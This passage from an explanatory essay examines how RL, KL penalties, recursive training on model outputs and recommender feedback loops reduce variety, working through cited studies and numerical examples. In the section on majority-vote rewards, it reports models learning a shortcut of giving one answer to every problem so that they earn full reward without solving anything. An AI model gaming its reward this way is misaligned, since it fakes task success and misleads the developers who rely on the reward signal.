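The plain gradient can favour a worse behaviour for a while. Suppose a common method has a share of 60% and succeeds 80% of the time, while a rare method has a share of 5% and always succeeds. The other 35% of attempts fail. The average reward is 0.53, so the common method's score rises at a rate of 0.60 × 0.27 = 0.16 and the rare method's at 0.05 × 0.47 = 0.02. The ratio between them therefore shifts towards the worse method, whereas the filter rule would have shifted it towards the better one. With unlimited samples, the better method recovers once the failures are nearly gone, but only slowly, because its small share keeps its updates small. This may explain the run in which Zhao and colleagues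 saw a common but less accurate code format take over.

### How far the expected-return argument goes

Sinha and colleagues derive from this equation that collapse is inevitable. In the code and prose example, collapse occurs only in the limit. As long as any failures remain, the share of code keeps growing relative to prose, and the share of prose tends to zero.

The collapse is much slower than they suggest, because the advantages shrink as failures disappear. They argue that the log ratio grows steadily, which would make the ratio grow exponentially. In the table, though, the log ratio's growth rate drops from 0.09 at the start to 0.008 by the time failures have fallen to 1%.

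Their abstract also says the log ratio evolves "linearly in their reward difference". That is the equation for the natural gradient, under which the log ratio of equally rewarded outcomes would not change. Their claim that collapse is independent of the optimisation algorithm therefore cannot be right.

Their experiments show the expected collapse. In one, an agent starts in the corner of a two-dimensional grid and moves until it decides to stop, and its reward depends on where it stops. The grid has four equally good regions. The researchers trained the agent with GRPO, a widely used RL method that compares each rollout with others from the same starting point, and added a bonus for random exploration. After training, the agent still stopped mostly in one region. This fits the theory, but the training used finite samples, so chance could also have given one region its early lead.

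A real language model has no separate score for "code" or "prose", so the equations show a pressure that plain RL can create, but not how large that pressure is.

### When judges prefer familiar text

Human judges prefer familiar text, so the reward they give a behaviour depends partly on how common it is, unlike the rewards considered so far. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias. They link it to findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

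They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Then they calculated each response's average probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable response tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight of this effect, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

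Zhang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with a reward higher by *d* wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Taken at face value, an α of 0.57 means a response wins 64% of comparisons if its average log-probability per token is higher by 1.

The association is clear, but bias may not explain all of it. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete. If clear writing is also more predictable, judges who prefer it are responding to quality as well as familiarity. Zhang and colleagues count only correctness as a response's true value, so their α would include both effects.

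To see what such a preference does in training, suppose the reward is the true value of a response plus α log π_ref(*x*), where π_ref is the base model. Putting this reward into the formula for RL with a KL penalty gives

π(*x*) ∝ π_ref(*x*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true value/β)

Among equally good responses, the trained model's probabilities are the base model's raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. If α equals β, the power is 2. For three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

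Within a single run, the sharpening has a limit because the familiarity term comes from the base model and stays fixed as the trained model changes. Over several rounds, the outcome depends on which model's outputs the judges find familiar. If the judges keep the original base model as their reference, the original shares are raised to the powers 2, 3 and 4 after successive rounds. If they become used to the latest model's outputs, each round squares the previous shares, so the powers are 2, 4 and 8.

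| Round | Familiarity stays fixed | Familiarity follows the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| 1 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 |
| 2 | 78.1 / 16.9 / 5.0 | 86.6 / 11.2 / 2.2 |
| 3 | 86.6 / 11.2 / 2.2 | 98.3 / 1.7 / 0.1 |

Zhang and colleagues did not study repeated rounds, so the last column shows only a possibility. It would happen only if people's tastes shifted with the text that models produce, or if developers retrained a machine judge on that text.

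The size of the effect in real training is also uncertain. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the measured α of 0.57 applies to the average per token. For responses of 200 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average is about 0.003 per unit of the total. With a β of 0.1, the power would then be about 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. A power of 1.03 can still matter for long texts. If two responses have total log-probabilities 20 apart, it multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.8.

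The power applies to each text separately, and a behaviour can include many texts. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to code, spread over fifty programs at 1% each, and 30% to prose, spread over three explanations at 10% each. Squaring each text's probability gives the programs a combined weight of 0.005 and the explanations 0.03, so prose becomes six times as common as code. Typicality bias therefore favours behaviours with predictable wording, even over more common ones.

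### When the most common answer earns the reward

Developers can also deliberately make the reward depend on a behaviour's share. If they have no answer key for a set of problems, they can sample several rollouts for each problem and reward those that gave the most common final answer.

Suppose a model answers the pens problem with £8 in 40% of rollouts, £6 in 35% and £4 in 25%. With unlimited samples, £8 wins every vote, and training moves the model towards always answering £8. If £6 had been the most common answer, training would have moved the model towards £6 just as strongly. If the correct answer is the most common one on 70% of problems, the model's accuracy ends at 70%, even if it started at 55%. On the other 30% of problems, the model stops giving the correct answer, even where it used to do so in a third of rollouts.

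A softer version gives each rollout a reward equal to the share of rollouts with the same answer. If developers weight the training data by this reward, each answer's new share is proportional to the square of its old share. The shares then follow the last column of the table above, and an answer that starts at 50% reaches 98% in three rounds.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained models with majority voting and several related rewards on 7,500 maths problems. The early results were good. Majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on a 500-problem test from 49% to 71%, compared with 75% for a model trained with the true answers. For methods that later collapsed, these figures come from the best version saved during training. As training continued, accuracy often fell sharply and the models' answers became less varied. Eventually a model gave the same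 final answer to every problem in a batch, and even across batches.

The vote on each problem cannot explain this collapse alone, because different problems have different majority answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut. A model that gives the same answer to every problem always matches its own majority vote, so it earns the full reward without solving anything. When they trained models with updates that affected only the reasoning before the answer, the models did not collapse. This supports their explanation, but that method also replaced the majority vote with the softer reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change.

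### The dispute over the KL penalty

Some researchers say the KL penalty protects against mode collapse, and others say it is part of the cause. Both groups use the same formula, in which the best distribution is the reference model's distribution multiplied by e^(*r*/β). Much of their disagreement comes from defining collapse differently.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical arguments and another to detect them. They add a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness to stabilise training, and they argue in an appendix that these terms prevent mode collapse. Their result assumes a finite list of possible outputs and a reference model that gives each a nonzero probability. Because e^(*r*/β) is never zero, every output then keeps a nonzero probability in the trained model.

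That probability may be far too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They assume that training reaches the best distribution exactly, and they ask whether that distribution is varied. For any two outputs,

log(π(*x*)/π(*y*)) = log(π_ref(*x*)/π_ref(*y*)) + (*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))/β

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if the reference model assigns two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the output with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The other output would still have a nonzero probability, as Juneja and colleagues say, but it would never appear in practice.

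*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how large a reward gap it takes for one strategy to dominate. If the best strategy has share *v* in the reference model, its final share is at least 1 − ε whenever the gap divided by β exceeds

ln((1 − *v*)(1 − ε)/(*v*ε))

For a strategy that starts at 10% and ends at 99%, this comes to 6.8. With a β of 0.1, the best strategy needs a lead of 0.68, which is most of the range of a reward between 0 and 1. With a β of 0.01, it needs only 0.068.

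When rewards are equal, the last term in the ratio formula disappears, and the trained model keeps the reference model's ratio whatever the value of β. If the reference model writes 98% code and 2% prose, and both are always correct, code remains 49 times as common as prose. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. By that standard, even a perfect copy of an uneven reference model has collapsed, although it is as varied as the original. The formula supports the narrower claim that training with a KL penalty and equal rewards neither reduces the variety of correct outputs nor evens out their shares.

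GX-Chen and colleagues first wrote that common settings tend to produce distributions with a single peak. They changed this to distributions with concentrated mass in the abstract of the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. This fits the equal-reward case better, because two correct answers that start at similar probabilities both remain common.

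If rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β determines which output becomes more probable. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two groups of good outputs, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower probability in the reference model. The formula predicts that the two become equally probable at a β of about 0.13. In the simulation, the lower-reward group was more probable at a β of 0.15 and the higher-reward group was more probable at 0.10, as predicted. Lowering β therefore helps a rare behaviour only if it earns a higher reward than the common one.

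The reward matters as much as the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the penalised objective falls short of its maximum by exactly β times the KL divergence between the model and the best distribution, so maximising the objective means matching that distribution. A suitable reward can make the best distribution any distribution over outputs that the reference model can produce. For example, a 90/10 split becomes even if the reward for each output is β times the log of its target share divided by its reference share, which is −0.59β for the common output and 1.61β for the rare one. The penalty therefore allows a varied result, but ordinary rewards for correctness are not designed to produce one.

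Sinha and colleagues see the KL penalty as only opposing the collapse caused by maximising expected return. They write that their equation for the plain gradient holds with or without the penalty, but the penalty adds terms to it. If code and prose again start at 50% and 20%, and the penalty uses the starting model as its reference, the penalty has no effect at first, so the ratio of code to prose rises as before. Later, the penalty brings the ratio back towards five to two, the ratio at the optimum for any β above zero. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this optimum, while Sinha and colleagues describe how the model changes during training. If β is small and training stops early, the model may never get close to the optimum.

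Some researchers have hoped to preserve variety by reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under this forward KL penalty, too, outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. They consider the penalty's strength and the rewards more important than the penalty's direction. But the direction can greatly affect the probability of a slightly worse output. If two outputs start out equally probable, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, the paper's formula for the forward penalty gives the better output a probability of 99.5% and the other 0.5%. That ratio is about 200 to 1, compared with about 10⁴³ to 1 under the reverse penalty, so the worse output can still turn up in a large sample.

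These theorems describe the exact penalty, but a language model has too many possible outputs for developers to compute it, so they estimate it from rollouts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four common ways of doing this, and only one gives the correct gradient on average. Another has an average gradient of zero, so it adds only noise, which sometimes made training unstable. A third caused training to break down. The fourth, which GRPO made popular, trained stably, but its gradient is also biased, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may in effect estimate the forward penalty. A developer who sets β and expects the standard formula to apply may therefore be training towards a different distribution.

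## How rare behaviours disappear by chance over repeated rounds

The calculations so far assumed unlimited samples. With a limited number, chance alone can remove a rare behaviour, as in the earlier example of prose missing from 64 solutions. If a behaviour has share *p*, the probability that *n* traces contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a share of 0.1%, the probability of losing the behaviour in one round is 37% with 1,000 traces and 0.7% with 5,000.

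A behaviour that remains after the round often has a different share. At a share of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 traces contains one example on average, but it may contain two or three, and the next model's share is then 0.2% or 0.3%. These rises and falls cancel out on average, but if a behaviour falls to zero, the next model has no traces to relearn it from.

### Resampling without any preference

Suppose a model writes stories with 1,000 different plots, each making up 0.1% of its output. In every round, developers sample 1,000 stories and train the next model on all of them, and that model learns the sample's plot shares exactly. The table shows the expected results. The average distance is calculated by treating two stories as identical if they have the same plot and completely dissimilar otherwise.

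| Round | Plots remaining | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 632 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 468 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 158 | 0.989 |
| 100 | about 20 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2 or 3 | 0.37 |

Each round multiplies the expected average distance by 1 − 1/*n*, so the distance takes about 0.7*n* rounds to halve. Rare plots disappear much sooner. After ten rounds, 84% of the plots have gone but the average distance has fallen by only 1%, so a developer who tracked only the average distance would miss nearly all of the loss.

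*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the idea of model collapse widely known. It shows that pure resampling must end with a single surviving behaviour. Each behaviour's chance of being the survivor equals its starting share, so one that starts at 60% is the survivor in 60% of runs.

Total collapse can take a very long time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that the number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples, *n*, times the entropy of the starting distribution. This is correct for two behaviours, but the standard result from population genetics, which uses the same mathematics for genes, is that the number of rounds levels off at about 2*n* when there are many. By either estimate, total collapse is not a practical threat to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

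But the relevant *n* can be much smaller. If developers sample 64 solutions to one maths problem in each round, the expected variety of solutions to that problem halves in 44 rounds. A model may avoid some of this loss by carrying over a method it still uses on other problems.

Chance can also remove a behaviour that selection favours. In the earlier example, prose succeeded 90% of the time and code 80%, so prose eventually took over from a starting share of 1%. But if prose appears in only one of 1,000 selected traces, it has about a 79% chance of disappearing before its higher success rate makes it common.

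### Imperfect fit and low-temperature sampling

Real models do not learn the share of each behaviour exactly. Shumailov and colleagues list three sources of error that can build up over rounds: too few samples, a model that cannot represent the true distribution, and a training procedure that does not find the best fit. Imperfect fit can add false content as well as remove true content. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate groups of values puts much of its probability in the gap between them, so the next model trains on values that no real example had.

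A neural network can keep a behaviour that is missing from one round's training data. It may still write prose after a round without any prose examples, especially if every round starts from the same pre-trained model. Chance loss is therefore less permanent in a language model than in a list of plots.

The way developers sample outputs can matter far more than chance. One sampling setting, temperature, controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature *T*, the software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature favours common choices.

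*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) describes training on low-temperature outputs as repeated sharpening. Suppose one token determines whether an output is code or prose, and code starts at 60%. At a temperature of 0.7, code's share rises to 64% after one round and 92% after five. After ten rounds, prose makes up less than one in a million outputs, even with unlimited samples.

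### Experiments with language and image models

Most experiments on model collapse combine these effects. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, on which they fine-tuned the next model, and so on for up to nine rounds.

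The researchers measured the models' perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later rounds used only model outputs, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round. However, they also trained for ten passes over the data in that setting instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the original data.

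The outputs became more predictable to the original model, but some were also stranger than anything it would have produced. By the ninth round, a passage about church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. This favours common text, as a low temperature does, so chance cannot explain all of the narrowing.

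In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured which aspects of language became less varied. They fine-tuned OPT-350M on people's writing, then trained each of five further models on its predecessor's outputs. They did this separately for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The table gives their results for stories, where the decline was greatest. The first measure is the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct, and the other two are based on average distances between sentences.

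| Source of the stories | Distinct three-word sequences | Variety of sentence structure | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| First model | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Sixth model | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Most of the decline in variety of wording came at the first step, before any model had trained on another's outputs, so it reflects the difference between this model and human writers more than the effect of the loop. Sentence structure lost most of its variety in later rounds, while variety of meaning changed little. Guo and colleagues used temperatures from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the task, and also excluded the least probable words, so these declines do not reflect chance loss alone.

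Links to code or data multiplied in the scientific abstracts, much as the goblins did. Real abstracts in the training data often contained such a link, and after a few rounds the model repeated them unnaturally, several to an abstract.

Repeatedly training models on earlier models' outputs can make the outputs more often correct but less varied. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a small model from scratch on 10,000 logical expressions, all of them true, such as "not (True and False)". They sampled 10,000 new expressions at a temperature of 0.8, trained a new model on them and repeated this for 50 rounds. The share of true expressions fell by about 20% in the first sample, but by round 6 every expression was true. By round 39, the model produced the same expression every time.

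Chance alone would have acted far more slowly. With 10,000 samples per round, chance would take about 20,000 rounds to eliminate all but one expression, and it would reduce the average distance by less than 1% in 39 rounds. The low temperature and imperfect fit are more likely causes.

Nobody filtered the expressions for correctness, so the rise was not due to selection for true answers. When Briesch and colleagues started with only false expressions, the model came to produce only false ones. When they started with an even mixture, two of five runs moved towards true expressions, one towards false ones, and two stayed even over ten rounds. The loop amplified whichever kind was more common, which looked like an improvement in the main experiment only because the more common kind was correct.

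Counting distinct outputs would have given a late warning. The number of unique expressions stayed stable for about ten rounds, even as their average distance fell steeply. The number then dropped to around 400 by round 15 and below 10 by round 21.

Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026), in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, found that the kind of loss also depends on the data. They repeatedly retrained image generators from scratch on their predecessors' outputs. When the original data was handwritten digits, the outputs stayed legible but became repetitive. When it was ImageNet-5, a more varied set of images, the outputs lost most of their recognisable objects within five rounds and ended up as textures or blobs of colour.

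Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to the data's compressibility, since digits need less information to describe. They used the same number of samples and the same training settings for both datasets. The worse results on the harder dataset may therefore be due to a poorer fit in each round as well as to its greater variety.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most of these experiments, each model's outputs replaced the previous training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulates instead, with new model outputs joining the older text. They tested both arrangements by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When new outputs replaced the old data, error on stories like the originals rose from round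 to round. When new outputs were added to the old data, error stayed level or fell. Because the original stories were also model-generated, the experiment tests the effect of keeping original data but not of keeping human writing.

Accumulated datasets are also larger, which could explain the benefit. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded the old data but generated more outputs each round to match the size of the accumulated dataset. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

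Their theory shows why keeping the old data helps. A linear model learns a relationship from noisy examples, labels a new set of examples with its predictions plus fresh noise, and passes them on to the next model. If the first model's error is *E*, then after *t* rounds the error is

- *E* × *t* when new data replaces old data
- *E* × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*t*²) when data accumulates.

The data added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total at that point, and squaring the error turns this into 1/*i*². The sum of these terms over all rounds never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If developers discard old data but generate ever larger sets of outputs, the terms become 1/*i* instead, and their sum grows without limit.

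| Round | Replace | Replace with growing datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The same reasoning applies to shares under pure resampling. With 64 original solutions and 64 new ones added in each round, the expected average distance never falls more than about 1% below its starting value. When new solutions replace the old ones, it halves in 44 rounds. Adding solutions also keeps every method in the original data available to later models.

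Accumulation limits the damage but does not remove it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data. In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, image generators trained on accumulated photographs of faces still varied the faces' gender but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Their error also kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement.

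Low temperature weakens the protection because each new batch over-represents the common behaviours. In the 60/40 example at a temperature of 0.7, code makes up 71% of the accumulated training data after ten rounds and 87% after a hundred. Prose's share keeps falling, though much more slowly than under replacement.

Briesch and colleagues found a similar pattern. They tried several ways of building the next dataset and sampled outputs at a temperature of 0.8 in each case.

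| Training data for the next model | Fall in variety after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the latest outputs | 100% |
| 90% from the previous dataset, 10% latest outputs | 68% |
| All earlier data plus new outputs | about 36% |
| All earlier data plus new outputs, with 10% fresh real data in each addition | 22% |
| All earlier data plus new outputs, with 25% fresh real data in each addition | about 11% |

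These are single runs of a small model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

To test the effect of temperature, Benati and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on novels and its own accumulated outputs. Its error on other novels barely changed at a temperature of 1, but rose about 90 times as fast at 0.7. They write that earlier analyses of accumulation fixed the temperature at 1. However, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried 0.3 and found that accumulation still prevented a rise in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' runs were short, so original stories still made up a substantial part of the data.

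### Whether a small synthetic fraction does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reach a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse*. They analyse a model that learns to predict a number from examples, some of them synthetic, meaning that another model produced them. They find that even if only 1% of the examples are synthetic, enlarging the training set can eventually stop improving the model, and that larger models can make the problem worse.

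For example, suppose the true average is 100, but the synthetic examples average 90. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the estimate approaches 99.9 as the number of examples grows, so more data doesn't remove the bias of 0.1. If individual values typically vary by 10, random error is about 1 with a hundred examples, which is much larger than the bias. With a million examples, random error is only 0.01, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the synthetic data.

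This is consistent with the limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found. In their equations, larger samples make every model in the chain more accurate, so the outputs passed to the next model also improve. In the example with the average, the synthetic source has the same fault however much data there is. A model can therefore remain stable over many rounds and still gain less from extra data than it would if all the data were real.

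*Strong Model Collapse* includes a test on a small GPT-2 model, while *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examines large-scale training and finds that the type of synthetic text matters. Mixing in rephrased natural text did not harm performance at foreseeable scales, but textbook-style text often did, even with a large proportion of natural text. The study covers only one round of training on synthetic data, so it cannot show whether losses build up over repeated rounds.

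The training procedure matters too. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. A simple two-stage procedure avoids this error. The proof concerns linear models, so it does not show that the procedure would work for a language model.

### What counts as model collapse

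Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. In one case, two groups looked at the same results from an image generator, whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

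Different definitions of collapse can also suggest different causes. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as losing rare content, but one of their theorems concerns the distance between a repeatedly refitted bell curve and the original. The curve's spread shrinks towards zero, so rare values do disappear. However, Schaeffer and colleagues show that the expected distance grows without limit because the curve's centre drifts away from where it started, not because its spread shrinks.

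They also assess which kinds of collapse are likely when developers train large models on web data that accumulates and improves in quality. The table groups their main conclusions.

| Meaning of collapse | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically or without limit | Unlikely |
| Rare content or whole kinds of content disappear | Some loss will occur, but its speed and extent are unclear |
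| Extra data improves models at a different rate | Possible, but the size of the change is unclear |

The first conclusion relies heavily on the accumulation study, of which Schaeffer was also a lead author. The second matters more for variety, because a limit on average error does not guarantee that rare content survives. A plot with a 0.1% share contributes so little to the average that a model could lose it without a visible rise in error.

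Theorists largely agree that a model tends to collapse when its outputs fully replace the data in every round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that collapse always occurs in a simple statistical model of this loop. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, shows for two simplified models that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data is retained. When outputs are added to the existing data instead, the result depends on further assumptions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that models can remain stable even as the proportion of real data shrinks towards zero, but constructs cases that collapse arbitrarily quickly when the standard assumptions fail.

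More recent work focuses on where model outputs come from rather than whether they are harmful. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources, but it collapses if its data comes, directly or through other models, from models with no stable source. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still makes the broader claims that collapse is generally irreversible and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it.

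The case for optimism also applies mainly to pre-training, where old web pages remain available. Post-training can come much closer to replacing old data, because RL and filtered fine-tuning may use only the latest model's outputs. A KL penalty or a fresh start from the base model can preserve some older behaviours. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved their limit for accumulated data, so it does not cover these loops, and they left the effect of human filtering to future work.

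## When users choose only from what the system shows them

In the loops described so far, a behaviour disappears when the model stops producing it. In a recommender system, an item can disappear from the data while it is still in the catalogue, because users can only click on what the system shows them. The same applies to the prose solutions that the homework site held back.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting error exposure bias. A shop's log records clicks and purchases but rarely dislikes. If a customer has never bought a teapot, she may dislike teapots, or the shop may never have shown her one. A model that treats every missing purchase as a lack of interest confuses the two cases.

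Asking people for ratings doesn't fully solve the problem, because they choose what to rate. Chen and colleagues cite a survey that compared ratings of randomly chosen items with ratings of items users had picked themselves. People tended to rate things they liked and were more likely to rate items they found especially good or bad.

### How a head start becomes a lead

Suppose a site has two videos, A and B, and half of all users would click on each one if they saw it. The site shows A to 60 users and B to the other 40, and gets 30 clicks on A and 20 on B. Counting every missing click as a lack of interest gives an estimate that 30% of the 100 users would click on A and 20% on B, when the true figure is 50% for both.

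If the site then shows the videos in proportion to their clicks, the split stays at 60/40 on average, so the head start persists without growing. Many recommenders favour the leading items more strongly than this. If the site shows each video in proportion to the square of its clicks, each round squares the ratio between their clicks.

| Round | Users who see A | Users who see B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
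|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 84 | 16 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 48 | 2 |

The site gets 50 clicks in every round, so its click rate gives no sign that B is disappearing.

The head start can also come from chance. Suppose two equally liked videos begin with one click each, and the site shows one at a time, with probability proportional to its clicks so far. By a standard result in probability, every long-run split of the clicks is equally likely, so half the time one video ends up with more than three quarters of them.

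### Users who become more alike than their tastes

The video example has only one kind of user. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users with different tastes. In each step, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item she hasn't had before. Her choice depends on how much she expects to like each item and how high the system ranks it. An item in tenth place has to appeal to her about six times as much as the top-ranked item to be chosen over it.

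The researchers compared a popularity ranking with three personalised methods. One matched items to users by their attributes, one used the choices of a user's friends, and one, matrix factorisation, inferred a few hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. They also tested a random ranking and an ideal system that was given each user's exact enjoyment of every item. The ideal system provides a baseline for how much users' choices overlap, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

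They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. They compared each user with the one the system rated most similar.

When Chaney and colleagues trained each system only once, users at first became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference faded. When they retrained the systems at every step, all except the random ranking made users more alike than the ideal system did. This difference kept growing, without a corresponding increase in how much users enjoyed their choices.

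Some users lost more enjoyment than others, relative to the ideal system, and those users had generally become more similar to their nearest neighbours. This does not prove that the similarity caused the loss, because a system that modelled someone's unusual taste crudely would both recommend things she enjoyed less and push her towards other people's choices.

Similarity between users is also distinct from how evenly they spread their choices over the catalogue. Matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users alike to a similar degree, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

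### Stronger effects on the smaller group

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started from real ratings instead of made-up preferences. They used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset in which 6,040 people gave about a million ratings to 3,706 films. Men made up 72% of the users and gave 75% of the ratings.

In a 20-round simulation, researchers trained a recommender each round, had simulated users pick films from its lists, and added the picks to the users' profiles. They tested three methods: a popularity ranking, a method that relies on users with similar ratings, and Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns to rank films a user has chosen above those the user hasn't. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the recommendations covered less of the catalogue. BPR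 began with relatively wide coverage and changed most steeply.

A short derivation explains the rise in popularity. If the log holds *D* ratings, and the system adds *K* ratings of films whose average popularity is higher by *θ*, the average popularity in the log rises by

*Kθ* ÷ (*D* + *K*)

The next recommender trains on this log. The derivation assumes that recommended films are always more popular than those in the log, so it describes how the bias spreads but does not prove that every recommender has it.

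Mansoury and colleagues also tracked the mix of genres in each profile. The profiles of men and women became more alike, mainly because women's profiles moved towards the original average for all users, which men's ratings dominated. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average. Women's profiles changed more from their own starting points than men's did.

Group size may be only part of the explanation. Women had rated an average of 144 films each and men 174, so adding the same number of films changes a woman's profile more. The simulation probably overstates how fast profiles drift, because its users chose films by rank alone, while real users can ignore a poor recommendation. The profiles are also only the system's record of people's tastes, so they can become less accurate even if the tastes stay the same.

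### More varied baskets and less varied sales

A recommender can increase the variety of what each person buys while reducing the variety across all shoppers. Suppose four shoppers each buy from a different category. If a recommender leads all four to split their spending between vitamins and batteries, each now buys from two categories instead of one, but as a group they buy from two instead of four.

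Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) tested seven recommenders for this pattern in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. They used about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. After a six-month starting period, they simulated 24 months of shopping and retrained each recommender monthly. For each purchase, a simulated shopper followed the recommender with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the shopper chose from a mixture of popular categories, their own past categories and unfamiliar ones.

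As shoppers relied more on recommendations, individual diversity rose with all seven recommenders, and collective diversity fell with all except NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven. The table compares NeuMF with LightGCN, which spreads information through a network of users and products. The changes are relative to shoppers who ignored recommendations.

| | LightGCN | NeuMF |
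|---|---|---|
| Inequality among the categories each person buys | Down about 11% | Down about 35% |
| Collective diversity | Down by up to 28% | Little changed when shoppers always follow the recommender |
| Similarity between shoppers | Up by as much as 110% | Down by as much as 33% |

When shoppers always followed LightGCN, it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and purchases in all other categories stopped. Retraining alone doesn't explain LightGCN's poor results, since NeuMF went through the same monthly cycle. Accurate recommendations didn't require this narrowing either, because the most accurate system largely avoided it.

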